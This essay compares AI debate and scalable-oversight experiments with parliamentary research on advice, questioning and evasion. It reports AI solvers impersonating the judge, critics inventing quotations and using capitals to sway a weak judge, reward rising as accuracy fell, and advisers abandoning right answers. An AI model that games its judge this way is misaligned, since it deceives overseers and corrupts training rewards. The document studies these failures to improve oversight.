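One AI model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both solver and critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems on its own and did not change during training. This setup is a looser form of AI debate than the 2018 game because the critic does not have to propose its own answer.

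The researchers compared debate with a baseline that had no critic, so that the judge saw only the solution. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model's verdicts train another. They also trained a version directly on the answer key, to estimate the best result they could hope for. In the other two versions they used the key only to measure accuracy. These are the results on problems that the model had not seen in training:

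| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays close to its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so does not know when to stop training.

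Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate other participants by inserting text that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When there was a critic, the solver did not learn to impersonate others, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

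Some of this improvement may not have come from debate. For debate, the researchers reduced the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep training stable, and used only half of each batch to train solutions. Slower learning could have delayed the hacking. They ran the baseline three times and debate four times, with slightly different settings, on one kind of problem. They acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the difference in peak accuracy is, because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

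### Judges outweigh instructions

Kenton and colleagues' standard instructions told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" who put the truth first and conceded when a solution was correct. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. Instructions to present the strongest possible evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour. The critic's reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution, and this affected its behaviour more than the instructions did.

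The same pressure can improve behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. One early response said, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." After training, the solver ignored the instruction and became about as accurate as a solver with normal instructions, presumably because correct answers were easier to defend. The researchers note that this is a mild test, because a system that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

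The critic could sometimes win without a good argument. When the researchers set no word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrain the players.

A weaker judge made the problem worse. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to under 50 words, the critic relied mostly on bluffing. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. When the researchers let the solver reply, accuracy recovered almost to the level of debates with the stronger judge, but the solver also began using capitals and making accusations against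 the critic.

The judge can also fail to reward the truth. In a further test, the researchers used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the right verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too reluctant to change its mind. A debater may therefore be able to find the right answer and still gain little by arguing for it.

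### Which findings depend on voters

In Proksch and Slapin's account, party leaders keep dissenters off the floor because a divided party may lose votes in elections. No one in an AI debate has this reason to silence a debater, so a designer can learn very little from the evidence about which members get to speak in Germany, the UK and the European Parliament.

Viganò's result is more applicable to AI debate. AI debaters have no home region to mention, but the effect of open access did not depend on how much members needed personal votes. Both of Viganò's explanations have a counterpart in training. Leaders who choose speakers for their message resemble a training process that samples several responses and reinforces those the judge prefers. A member who changes a speech to be chosen again resembles the debater this training produces. The comparison gives reason to expect that control over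 who is rewarded will change what speakers say, but we cannot use it to predict which habits an AI debater will pick up.

The finding on emotive language is harder to apply to AI debaters. Politicians in a high-profile debate can reach more voters, whereas an AI debater receives the same reward however many people read the transcript. Making AI debates public would therefore not make debaters use more emotive language unless public reactions affected their training. Emotive language could still spread because it sways the judge, as bold type and capitals did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. That experiment is much better evidence on this point than any finding from the House of Commons.

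Park's finding does not apply directly to AI debate, because AI debaters always have some influence over the decision. The closest parallel is a critic faced with a correct solution. It has no valid objection, but it is rewarded for each vote it changes by raising doubts. Kenton and colleagues saw critics in this position quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These objections occasionally won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

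AI debaters may well adapt to their audience more completely than politicians do. A member of parliament has to consider constituents, party leaders, colleagues and journalists, and a claim that pleases one may alienate another. The debaters in these experiments had to persuade only one, unchanging judge. A trick that works on such a judge may work on almost every question, whereas mathematical skills have to be learned mostly topic by topic. Kenton and colleagues suggest this as one reason learning to persuade the judge generalised more easily than learning to solve problems. No parliamentary study in this area measures an effect as large as impersonation in nearly every response.

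An AI debater's opponent is also a stronger check than a politician's. A politician who exaggerates to please voters may lose nothing when the other side objects, because many of those voters will never hear the objection. In an AI debate, the judge reads both sides, and any vote the opponent wins directly reduces the debater's reward. This may be why the solver stopped impersonating the judge once it faced a critic. But an opponent cannot protect the judge from whoever speaks last, because no one can reply.

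Developers should check the judge against questions with known answers throughout training, since a rising reward may mean only that the debaters have become more persuasive. They could also remove bold type, capitals and any text that claims to come from the judge before the judge reads the transcript. This would be easy to test, but it would only stop tricks that someone had already noticed. They would also need to repeat the checks with human judges, because people may have different weaknesses from a small AI model that resembles the debaters it judges.

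## Whether two opposed advisers inform a decision-maker

An opponent can protect a judge from a false argument only if the judge learns something from hearing two sides disagree. Political scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s in the informational theory of legislative rules. The theory assumes that members of a legislature know what outcome they want but not which policy would produce it. Committee members know more, but they want a slightly different outcome, so they slant their advice. Theorists work out how much the legislature can still learn from them, and whether it does better by keeping or giving up the power to amend the committee's proposals.

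For most major bills, the US House of Representatives chooses between an open rule, which lets members amend the bill on the floor, and a closed rule, which lets them only accept or reject it. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (Ambrus, Sándor and You, 2012) reports that House leaders have restricted amendments more often since 1979.

### A model of slanted advice

Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel (1989) built the standard model of two advisers who lean in opposite directions. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, ran the first laboratory test of it. Their version has three steps:

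1. Chance picks the best policy, θ, from the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. Both advisers see θ, but the decision-maker does not.
2. The advisers send their messages at the same time.
3. The decision-maker chooses a policy, a, and loses (a − θ)².

One adviser, called High, wants the policy to be θ + b, and the other, Low, wants θ − b, so b measures how biased they are. Each adviser's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen policy and their own ideal. When the decision-maker is free to choose any policy, the messages are cheap talk, meaning that the advisers can send any message without penalty and the decision-maker cannot check it.

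Suppose θ is 0.8 and b is 0.1, so that High wants 0.9 and Low wants 0.7.

| What the decision-maker does | Policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Averages what the two advisers want | 0.8 | 0 |
| Follows one adviser | 0.9 or 0.7 | 0.01 |
| Ignores both and picks the midpoint | 0.5 | 0.09 |

A decision-maker does much better with one biased adviser than with none, so a second adviser can add little. The decision-maker loses nine times as much by ignoring two advisers as by trusting one.

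Averaging works only if the advisers ask for what they want, and they have a reason not to. If they expect the decision-maker to average, High will ask for 1, the maximum, and Low will ask for 0.4. The average is then 0.7, which is what Low wanted. A decision-maker who realizes this can add 0.1 back, but if Low expects the correction, Low will ask for 0.2 instead. Battaglini and colleagues continue this reasoning and find that by the fifth step High says 1 and Low says 0 whatever θ is, so the decision-maker learns nothing from their messages.

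### Why theorists disagreed about the best rule

Under the open rule, the decision-maker can choose any policy after hearing both advisers. Under the closed rule, the decision-maker must choose between High's proposal and a fixed status quo, which was 0.5 in the experiment. Low can comment but not make a proposal.

Gilligan and Krehbiel assumed that a decision-maker under the open rule would treat conflicting messages as worthless and choose 0.5. The threat of that choice can deter an adviser from contradicting an honest report. Suppose b is 0.1. If θ is 0.8, Low wants 0.7 and prefers 0.8 to 0.5, so Low has no reason to contradict an honest report from High. But if θ is 0.65, Low wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.65, so Low gains by disagreeing. The decision-maker therefore learns θ exactly if it lies outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7, and chooses 0.5 if it lies inside.

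Under the closed rule, High can use its proposal power to its advantage. If θ is 0.8, High proposes 0.9 and the decision-maker accepts, since the status quo of 0.5 would be worse. If θ is 0.7, High would like 0.8, but Low would rather keep the status quo. High offers 0.7, which Low likes as much as 0.5.

To compare the rules, Gilligan and Krehbiel split the decision-maker's expected loss into two parts:

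expected loss = Var(a − θ) + (E[a − θ])²

The variance measures how much information the decision-maker fails to use. The second term measures slant, or how far policy departs from the best one on average. They predicted that the closed rule would produce more slant but waste less information, because High gains from putting knowledge into the proposal. On balance, the open rule would be better when b is 0.1 and the closed rule when b is 0.2.

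Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, reached a different conclusion from the same game. If the advisers always agree in equilibrium, the decision-maker never sees a disagreement, so theorists are free to choose how the decision-maker would react to one. Krishna and Morgan made the reaction depend on exactly what each adviser said, so that neither could gain by departing from the truth. The open rule can then reveal θ perfectly, while the closed rule always wastes some information.

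Both solutions are mathematically sound, so the better rule depends on how people react when their advisers contradict each other, which theory alone cannot settle.

### The laboratory test

Battaglini and colleagues recruited 320 undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They tested three arrangements (two advisers under the open rule, two under the closed rule, and one under the open rule), each with a bias of 10 or 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each student kept one role for 30 rounds, while the computer reshuffled the groups. Students earned 100 points minus one fiftieth of the squared distance between the chosen policy and their own ideal, but never less than zero. If the worked case is rescaled to 0 to 100, the decision-maker would earn 98 points by following one adviser and 82 by ignoring both.

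The table shows the decision-maker's average loss, in squared distance. Choosing 50 every time would give an average loss of about 833. The predictions for a single adviser come from the standard model of one-sided advice, which both pairs of theorists used for comparison.

| Arrangement | Bias | Gilligan and Krehbiel's prediction | Krishna and Morgan's prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
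| One adviser, open rule | 10 | 308 | 308 | 134 |
| Two advisers, open rule | 10 | 53 | 0 | 94 |
| Two advisers, closed rule | 10 | 73 | 13 | 131 |
| One adviser, open rule | 20 | 608 | 608 | 383 |
| Two advisers, open rule | 20 | 427 | 0 | 307 |
| Two advisers, closed rule | 20 | 187 | 107 | 368 |

Slanted advice was useful in every arrangement, since all the observed losses are well below 833, but it was less useful when the bias was larger. With two advisers, under both rules, every session with a bias of 20 had a larger loss than every session with a bias of 10. This counts against Krishna and Morgan's solution for the open rule, in which bias should not matter.

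The open rule did better than the closed rule at both levels of bias, although the difference was only marginally significant at the lower level (p = 0.057) and not significant at the higher one. The closed rule did worse because High usually proposed their own ideal and the decision-maker usually accepted it, which left policies six or seven points too high on average. At the lower bias, High's ideal became policy in 60.5% of rounds and the decision-maker's own ideal in only 3%. The two rules did not differ significantly in how much information they wasted, so the experiment did not confirm the closed rule's supposed informational advantage.

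The comparison between one adviser and two matters most for AI debate. Adding an opposed adviser did not significantly reduce the loss at either level of bias. The average loss was about 30% lower with two advisers at the lower bias and 20% lower at the higher one, but each comparison had only four groups of students per arrangement, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of that size. In a follow-up with new students, Low could state a range instead of a single number under the closed rule. At the lower bias, the loss fell to 75, significantly below the 134 with one adviser.

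Records from the US House fit the finding about bias. Ambrus and colleagues studied bills from 2001 to 2011 and measured each sponsor's bias by how far their voting record was from the majority leader's. Almost all bills from sponsors close to the leader went to the floor under a closed rule, while almost none from the most distant sponsors did. This is consistent with a legislature giving up its power to amend only when it trusts the proposer. But leaders also have a partisan reason to protect their allies' bills, and the researchers acknowledge that other considerations probably matter.

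### The confusion effect

Battaglini and colleagues attribute the small benefit of a second adviser to what they call the confusion effect. Decision-makers with one adviser tended to follow the advice, which kept them from making very large mistakes because the advice rose and fell with θ. Decision-makers who heard two conflicting recommendations sometimes ignored both and chose 50. Gilligan and Krehbiel had assumed that the threat of this reaction would keep advisers in agreement, but in the laboratory the advisers disagreed almost all the time.

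The evidence for confusion is suggestive. With two advisers under the open rule, decision-makers chose a policy within half a point of 50 in 4% of rounds at the lower bias and 10.7% at the higher bias, although θ was that close to 50 in at most about 1% of rounds. They chose such policies less often with one adviser, but the difference was significant only at the higher bias.

Some of these choices may not have been confused. Advisers exaggerated far beyond what they wanted. At the higher bias, their ideals were at most 40 points apart, but their messages were 75 points apart on average, and they often sent 0 and 100. A decision-maker who sensibly averages 0 and 100 also arrives at 50. The exaggeration may have removed the information that the decision-maker seemed to ignore.

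The students also lost little by freezing. An average loss of 94 is worth about two points out of 100, and the difference between one adviser and two was worth less than two points at either level of bias. People with more at stake might work harder to make sense of conflicting advice.

### When lying has a price

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, found a similar result in a game closer to AI debate. A computer drew a number between −100 and 100, and the decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One adviser always wanted the answer "positive" and the other "negative", whatever the truth. Debaters with assigned answers are in the same position. The advisers in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, by contrast, want a policy fairly close to the best one.

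An adviser gained 800 extra points if the decision-maker chose the answer the adviser wanted, and lost 8.33 points for each unit of exaggeration. An adviser who saw −10 and reported 10 would lose 167 points for the chance of winning 800. A lie of 96 units would cancel the whole gain, so a decision-maker who believed "positive" only when the report was 96 or more would never be fooled. An adviser who had seen a positive number could exaggerate enough to report 96 and still gain points overall. Perfect decisions were therefore possible in theory, with one adviser or two.

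In an experiment with 192 students at the University of Trento, decision-makers guessed correctly 72.2% of the time with one adviser and 74.0% with two. Competition between advisers had no significant effect on the decision-makers' earnings. Two advisers together spent twice as much on lying as a single adviser did.

Adding a second adviser had both a benefit and a drawback, which the average does not show. With two advisers, decision-makers were right 95% of the time when the reports agreed on the sign and 49% of the time when they conflicted. These figures imply that the reports conflicted in a little under half the rounds. With one adviser, decision-makers were right only 29% of the time when the adviser misstated the sign, so a second adviser improved their chances against a liar. However, a second adviser also allowed liars to discredit an honest one. When the number was positive and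 a lone adviser reported this, decision-makers were right 83% of the time, but when an opponent contradicted such a report, they were right only about half the time.

Boudreau and McCubbins also studied competing advisers who pay for lies, but with a fixed penalty for each false statement.

### One AI adviser or two

The apparent conflict between the laboratory results and Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, in which debate consistently outperformed consultancy, comes mainly from how informative the single adviser's recommendation is. A consultant defends a randomly assigned answer, so the recommendation itself carries no information. A lone adviser in the Hong Kong experiment leaned in a known direction but still gave higher numbers when θ was higher. It is therefore much easier for debate to outperform a consultant than an adviser of this kind.

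Kenton and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was correct for 88% of questions about a text the judge could not see, and for 84% of the text-only questions where both had the same information. Open debate adds an opponent that argues against the adviser's answer. Judges accepted the adviser's answer at least as often without an opponent as with one. The opponent helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to reject slightly more right ones. For questions about a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall with the lone adviser.

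This is the same trade-off as in Trento. An invented example shows why a designer might still prefer debate. Suppose an adviser answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A judge who always believes it, as under the OpenTrust protocol, is right 84% of the time and catches none of its errors. Now suppose that in a debate the judge accepts 90% of the adviser's right answers and only half of its wrong ones. The judge is still right about 84% of the time (75.6 + 8), but catches half of the adviser's errors. If the verdicts are used as a training reward, only the second judge rewards right answers more than wrong ones.

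These results belong to the history of the field. The strongest debater was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced several times.

### Letting the advisers change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested a different remedy for conflicting advice in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in July 2026. Instead of asking a weak judge to choose between two strong advisers, they asked the advisers to settle the disagreement themselves. The procedure has four steps:

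1. Two AI advisers answer the question separately and give their reasons.
2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the specific premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reads the transcript and answers.

The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two advisers had disagreed and exactly one of them was right. They compared the procedure with debate, in which neither adviser could change its answer, and with double consultancy, in which both advisers wrote five turns of argument without seeing each other's. These are the averages over two pairs of advisers, two weak judges and three sets of questions:

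| What the judge sees | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Two advisers trying to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

Most of the gain from 19.6% to 49.2% under debate could come from narrowing a long list of options down to two. One of the two was always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would score about 50%, and the debates did no better than that. Double consultancy did better than debate in eight of the twelve combinations of advisers, judge and question set, which suggests that letting the advisers attack each other's arguments made the judge's task harder.

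Disagreement resolution did best on average, but the judge contributed very little. The advisers agreed on at least 96% of the questions in every set, and in the cases the researchers checked, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. This is close to OpenTrust. Always following the more accurate adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6%, but a judge would need to know in advance which adviser that was.

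A short calculation shows when letting advisers agree is a good idea. Let q be the judge's chance of picking the right side of an unresolved disagreement, and assume that the judge always accepts an agreed answer. Then

accuracy in debate = q

accuracy with resolution = P(agree on the right answer) + q × P(still disagree)

Resolution works better than debate when the share of agreements that are right is greater than q, the judge's chance of picking the right side after hearing the dispute. In this study, about 62% of agreements were right, so resolution helped judges who were close to guessing. A judge who could pick the right side 70% of the time would do better to hear the dispute. The results for one pair of advisers fit this pattern. Resolution led by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges, while debate led by about three points with stronger ones.

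The danger is that the adviser with the right answer gives it up, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. GPT-4o adopted the other adviser's answer in 86% of its moves, and more than a third of its moves were from a right answer to a wrong one. When GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4 on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, judges scored about 38% after disagreement resolution and 57% after double consultancy. On those questions, the judges would have done better seeing the original disagreement.

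The researchers assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth. They say that debate would be just as vulnerable to dishonest advisers as disagreement resolution, but this is doubtful, because in a debate one adviser gains by exposing the other's lie, while in disagreement resolution neither loses anything by going along with it. The experiment also involved no training. If developers rewarded advisers whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, the quickest way to earn the reward would be to agree on something plausible.

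### Reasons that a judge can check

The advisers in the laboratory games could send only numbers. In an AI debate with assigned answers, the recommendations alone are even less informative because one debater always says A and the other always says B, so the judge can learn only from their reasons. These fixed recommendations are the extreme form of the exaggeration in Gilligan and Krehbiel's game, where High always says 1 and Low always says 0.

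Economic experiments suggest that competition helps more when advisers cannot lie. Albertazzi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Sheth in which advisers could only tell the truth or stay silent. Competition led them to reveal more and left decision-makers better off. An adviser gains nothing by hiding an awkward fact if an opponent will reveal it.

AI debate falls between these two cases. When debaters quote from a hidden text and software verifies the quotations, they cannot invent evidence but can still quote selectively or misinterpret a passage. Kenton and colleagues found that debate outperformed direct answering on these tasks, except with the weakest judge. On text-only tasks without a hidden text, even the strongest judge, which was the same model as the debaters, was less accurate with debate than when it answered alone.

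Most of the benefit to judges seems to come from evidence they can check. Even weak judges did best when they read the whole text and heard no debate. Debate is still worth having when the source is too long or too technical for the judge to read, but its value then depends on whether the debaters pick out the passages that matter.

Reasons also make a disagreement more useful. A decision-maker who hears only "100" from one adviser and "40" from the other has no reasoning to examine. In the debate about counting primes, the reasons narrow the disagreement to a question the judge can check, so a confused judge could do better than ignore both sides. But the judge has to be able to answer that last question. In the 2026 comparison, debaters gave their reasons at length, and weak judges still did no better than chance.

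Researchers could easily test AI judges for the confusion effect by recording the judge's probability for each answer before and after it hears one adviser, and again with two, and counting how often it ends near 50% or returns to its original view. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish a judge that was confused from one that weighed both arguments and chose wrongly. In the 2026 human experiment, judges became more accurate after debates, so opposed advisers do not always confuse people.

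### Choosing between two answers

Most AI debates partly resemble a closed rule because the judge must choose between two answers. Under the closed rule, High writes the proposal, and the decision-maker's preferred policy is usually not on offer. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, however, the researchers chose both answers, one right and one wrong, so no debater could slant the options. The main disadvantage that the closed rule showed in the laboratory therefore does not apply.

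When AI debate is used outside the laboratory, nobody may know the right answer in advance, and the debaters may have to supply the options. The closest legislative parallel to this is what Gilligan and Krehbiel called the modified rule, under which both advisers make proposals and the legislature chooses among those and the status quo. Krishna and Morgan showed that the modified rule, like the open rule, can in theory use all of the advisers' information. Battaglini and colleagues did not test the modified rule, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would manage this in practice.

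The modified rule also keeps the status quo available, which most AI debates do not. A legislator who cannot tell which adviser is right can leave the law as it is. In the worked case, this gives a loss of 0.09, which is poor but tolerable. A judge who must pick one of two answers has no such option, and can only guess if they ignore both debaters. If both answers are wrong, even a perfect judge will choose a wrong one. Designers could let the judge reject both answers, at least where doing nothing is safe. They would then have to decide how to reward the debaters after a rejection, because a debater who expects to lose would gain by confusing the judge into rejecting both. Low does the same in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model when θ is 0.65.

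## Interventions: questions put to a speaker mid-speech

A judge can use questions to get an explanation from a debater, and debaters can use them to press each other to commit to a clear position. Legislatures let members question each other in several ways, which differ mainly in whose permission the questioner needs.

| Form | Whose permission the questioner needs | What the person questioned can do |
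|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The speaker's, usually through the chair | Refuse, or pause the speech and reply |
| Short intervention (German Bundestag) | Only the chair's | Reply, but not prevent it |
| Interjection | Nobody's | Ignore it or answer back |
| Formal question (Canada's Question Period) | Nobody's, given a place in the speaking order | Reply, perhaps to a different question |

Interventions are especially useful for studying evasion, because a speaker who doesn't want to face a question has to refuse it in public.

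### Who asks and who refuses in the Bundestag

In the Bundestag, an intervention has four steps:

1. A member in the chamber signals a wish to intervene.
2. The president chairing the debate asks the speaker whether they will allow it.
3. The speaker agrees or refuses.
4. If the speaker agrees, the member asks the question or makes the remark, and the speaker replies before going on.

In 2014 the Conservative Ulrich Lange accepted an intervention from Matthias Gastel of the Greens. Gastel said the government was assessing just under 1,000 of the country's 25,000 bridges, and asked about the other 24,000. Lange replied that the government had singled out the bridges that urgently needed repair. In 2019 Götz Frömming, of the far-right AfD, refused a question from a Social Democrat and said he wanted to finish without interruption.

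The minutes record refusals as well as acceptances. Koch and Küpfer (2025), in *The politics of seeking and avoiding discourse in parliament*, used software to extract all 14,595 attempted interventions from 1990 to 2020, when the rules on interventions did not change. They checked 1,000 passages by hand and found that the software had got every detail right in about 90% of them. The average intervention was 87 words, long enough to make an argument.

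To study who asks questions, Koch and Küpfer paired each speech with every member who could have intervened in it, producing almost 60 million pairs. They used party manifestos to estimate how far apart the speaker and the other member were on a six-point scale. Attempts to intervene were 1.32 times as frequent for each extra point of distance, and 4.22 times as frequent when an opposition member faced a government speaker as in all other combinations.

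Speakers refused about 16% of requests. The refusal rate rose to 28% in the term that began in 2017, when the AfD entered the Bundestag. The AfD made more requests than any other party, and speakers from other parties refused almost half of them. Over the whole period, the predicted chance that a speaker would accept a request was about 96% for a questioner one point away and about 85% for one five points away. Government speakers also seemed more likely to refuse the opposition, but this difference was not statistically significant.

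Koch and Küpfer explain the pattern by the risks each side faces. The questioner chooses the moment and probably has a good point ready, and nobody notices the questions a member decides not to ask. A speaker who accepts a question has to answer without preparation, but refusing may look like an inability to answer. Members with more years in parliament accepted more interventions and requested fewer, which fits this account.

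The researchers' estimates suggest that growing polarisation will not make these exchanges rarer, although the researchers worry that it will. As distance increases from one point to five, attempts become about three times as frequent (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.04), while acceptance falls by only about a tenth. Distant critics should therefore get roughly 2.7 times as many questions accepted as close allies do. The right to refuse questions reduces criticism in the Bundestag but is far from stopping it.

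This evidence is correlational, as Koch and Küpfer acknowledge, and they did not measure whether the questions or replies were true. A speaker who refuses to take a question from a distant critic may fear a strong objection or may only expect a hostile one. Some refusals to take questions from the AfD may reflect a general reluctance to engage with that party.

### Interjections and expertise

Members can challenge a speaker without permission by calling out. Diener (2024), in *Explaining Interruption Behavior in Parliament*, studied these interjections in the Bundestag from 2017 to 2021 and estimated how likely each pair of members was to produce one. Interjections were more likely between members who were experts on the same topics. Opposition members were the most likely to interject, against both the government and other opposition parties. Members of the governing parties were the least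 likely to interject against each other.

Diener concludes that experts may regularly use interjections to communicate with each other, although members can misuse them for personal attacks. Experts have an incentive to show their party leaders that they are active on their subject. They are also probably more likely to be in the chamber when that subject is debated, which could produce the same pattern.

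New members were less likely to interject, but Koch and Küpfer found that they requested more interventions. Perhaps newcomers prefer the form of challenge that the rules protect, though the two studies cover different periods.

Expertise is a reason to let AI debaters question each other, because a debater can usually spot a weak point in the other's case better than the judge can. There is less reason to allow interjections. Members of parliament call out partly because they have little speaking time, while an AI debater always has another turn. Interjections also make the speech harder for a judge to follow.

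### Whether questions get relevant answers

A speaker who accepts a question may still not answer it. In Canada's House of Commons, members question the government for 45 minutes every sitting day, with 35 seconds for each question and each answer. The government chooses who replies. *Measuring the Quality of Answers in Political Q&As with Large Language Models* (Alvarez and Morrier, 2025) analysed the 58,343 exchanges from 2006 to 2021.

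They measured relevance by how easily a language model could pick out the real answer to a question from a random set of other answers. A specific reply is easy to match to its question, while a vague one could belong to many. The model turns each question and each answer into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector x and the answer's vector y:

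cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. During training, the model turns these scores into a probability for the real answer:

P(real answer) = exp(α cos(x, y)) / Σ exp(α cos(x, yⱼ))

The sum covers every answer in the set, and α is a fixed constant. Training adjusts the vectors to maximize this probability. Suppose α is 10, the real answer scores 0.6, and the other two score 0.4 and 0.3. The probability is then 403 / (403 + 55 + 20), or 84%. If the minister had given a vaguer answer that scored 0.4, the probability would have been 42%.

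The model had already learned from 215 million questions and answers on online forums. Alvarez and Morrier trained it further on 5% of the parliamentary exchanges and scored 94% of them, keeping the rest to tune the training. They also sorted 500 answers by hand:

| Type of answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gives the information or states the government's position | 0.627 |
| Answers only in part, or only by implication | 0.545 |
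| Does not answer | 0.433 |

The average score across all scored exchanges was 0.539, so the typical answer resembled a partial one. Government backbenchers received by far the most relevant answers, often to friendly questions that ministers' aides had probably arranged. Smaller opposition parties received more relevant answers than the official opposition, and so did parties whose views were closer to the government's. These are correlations, and differences in the questions may explain some of them.

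A minister who was asked why Canadians should trust the prime minister on China congratulated four newly elected members, and the answer received one of the lowest scores. The highest-scoring reply, to a government backbencher's question about payments to injured veterans, repeated the question's own figure of $4,000 to $6,000 a month. Alvarez and Morrier acknowledge that an answer can score well by rephrasing the question, and that the score does not measure factual accuracy. Their conclusion that Question Period lets members obtain "insightful answers" therefore goes further than their evidence, which shows only that most answers are on topic.

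### How listeners miss an evasion

An audience may not notice when a speaker answers a question related to the one asked. *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) tested this in four experiments with a staged political debate. One speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care. Some listeners heard the moderator ask about health care, while others heard a question about illegal drugs, which made the answer a dodge. Afterwards, the listeners tried to pick the original question from four options.

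In the first experiment, 88% of people with no special instructions remembered the question when the speaker had answered it, but only 39% did after a dodge. When the researchers told people in advance to check whether the speakers answered their questions, 69% remembered the question after a dodge. When they told people to think about whether they liked the speakers, only 25% remembered it, the rate expected from guessing.

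The dodge worked less well when the question was about something very different from the answer. In the second experiment, 54% of listeners remembered the question about drugs, but 70% remembered the one about the War on Terror, and listeners liked and trusted the speaker less after the more obvious dodge. In the third experiment, listeners rated a speaker who dodged fluently higher than one who answered the right question with pauses and "um"s (an average of 3.24 versus 2.78 on a scale from 1 to 6).

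In the fourth experiment, the share of viewers who remembered the question after a dodge rose from 39% to 88% when the question stayed on the screen during the answer. Rogers and Norton assigned people to the two versions at random, so the display caused the improvement. However, they tested only one scripted answer, and this experiment measured people's memory of the question, not their opinion of the speaker. They also warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" might make dodging easier.

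These results help explain why evasion can succeed in a legislature. In Canada, even the replies that Alvarez and Morrier classed as non-answers were usually closer to the question than a random reply would be. Listeners are most likely to miss dodges that stay close to the question.

A judge in an AI debate can usually scroll back and reread the question, so they may be harder to fool than someone watching a video. But the judge also has more to keep track of, because a debate can contain many questions and objections. Displaying each question in full beside its reply would take almost no effort.

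### Why OpenAI's researchers added cross-examination

Evasion was one of the first problems researchers met when they tested AI debate with people. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran trials in which human experts debated physics puzzles before a judge who did not know the subject. One debater was honest and the other defended a worse answer. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues write in *Writeup* that they wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

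In free-text debates, the dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or ask a different one in return. In a debate about melting ice, for example, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had an uneven density. The other debater asked what that meant and then added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered, even though they were clever and motivated and spent about an hour on each debate question.

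The team then made the debaters choose one disputed claim in each round and argue only about that. This narrowed the debate, but the dishonest debater could now exploit ambiguous words. Suppose an iceberg containing a large air bubble is floating in a full tub, and the dishonest debater argues as follows:

1. When the air escapes, the iceberg sits lower and displaces more water.
2. The water therefore spills over.

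If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the first step is true but the second does not follow. If it includes the air, the second step follows but the first is false. The dishonest debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. With only 250 characters per argument, the honest debater struggled to explain the trick.

Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to stop this. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to anything said since, so it cannot adapt its answer to the latest attack. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether the displacement includes the air, then attack the second step if the copy says no or the first step if it says yes. If the copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the contradiction to the judge.

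The exchange takes place outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on it unless one side quotes it. The questioner may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to quote. If a dishonest debater gives one meaning 70% of the time and another 30%, the chance that ten answers include both is about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 0.3¹⁰).

In theory, cross-examination also extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that is at least as large and includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. A debater could not write out such a solution for the judge, but copies of the debater that answer questions about parts of the solution have to stay consistent, as if they had committed to all of it in advance.

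Human debaters cannot be copied, so the team devised substitutes for copying. In one, two debaters go back to an earlier round whenever an answer surprises the questioner. In another, which the team had not tested, a teammate who has left the room answers the question without knowing how the debate has gone. The rule is easier to apply to AI systems because developers can rerun them from any earlier point.

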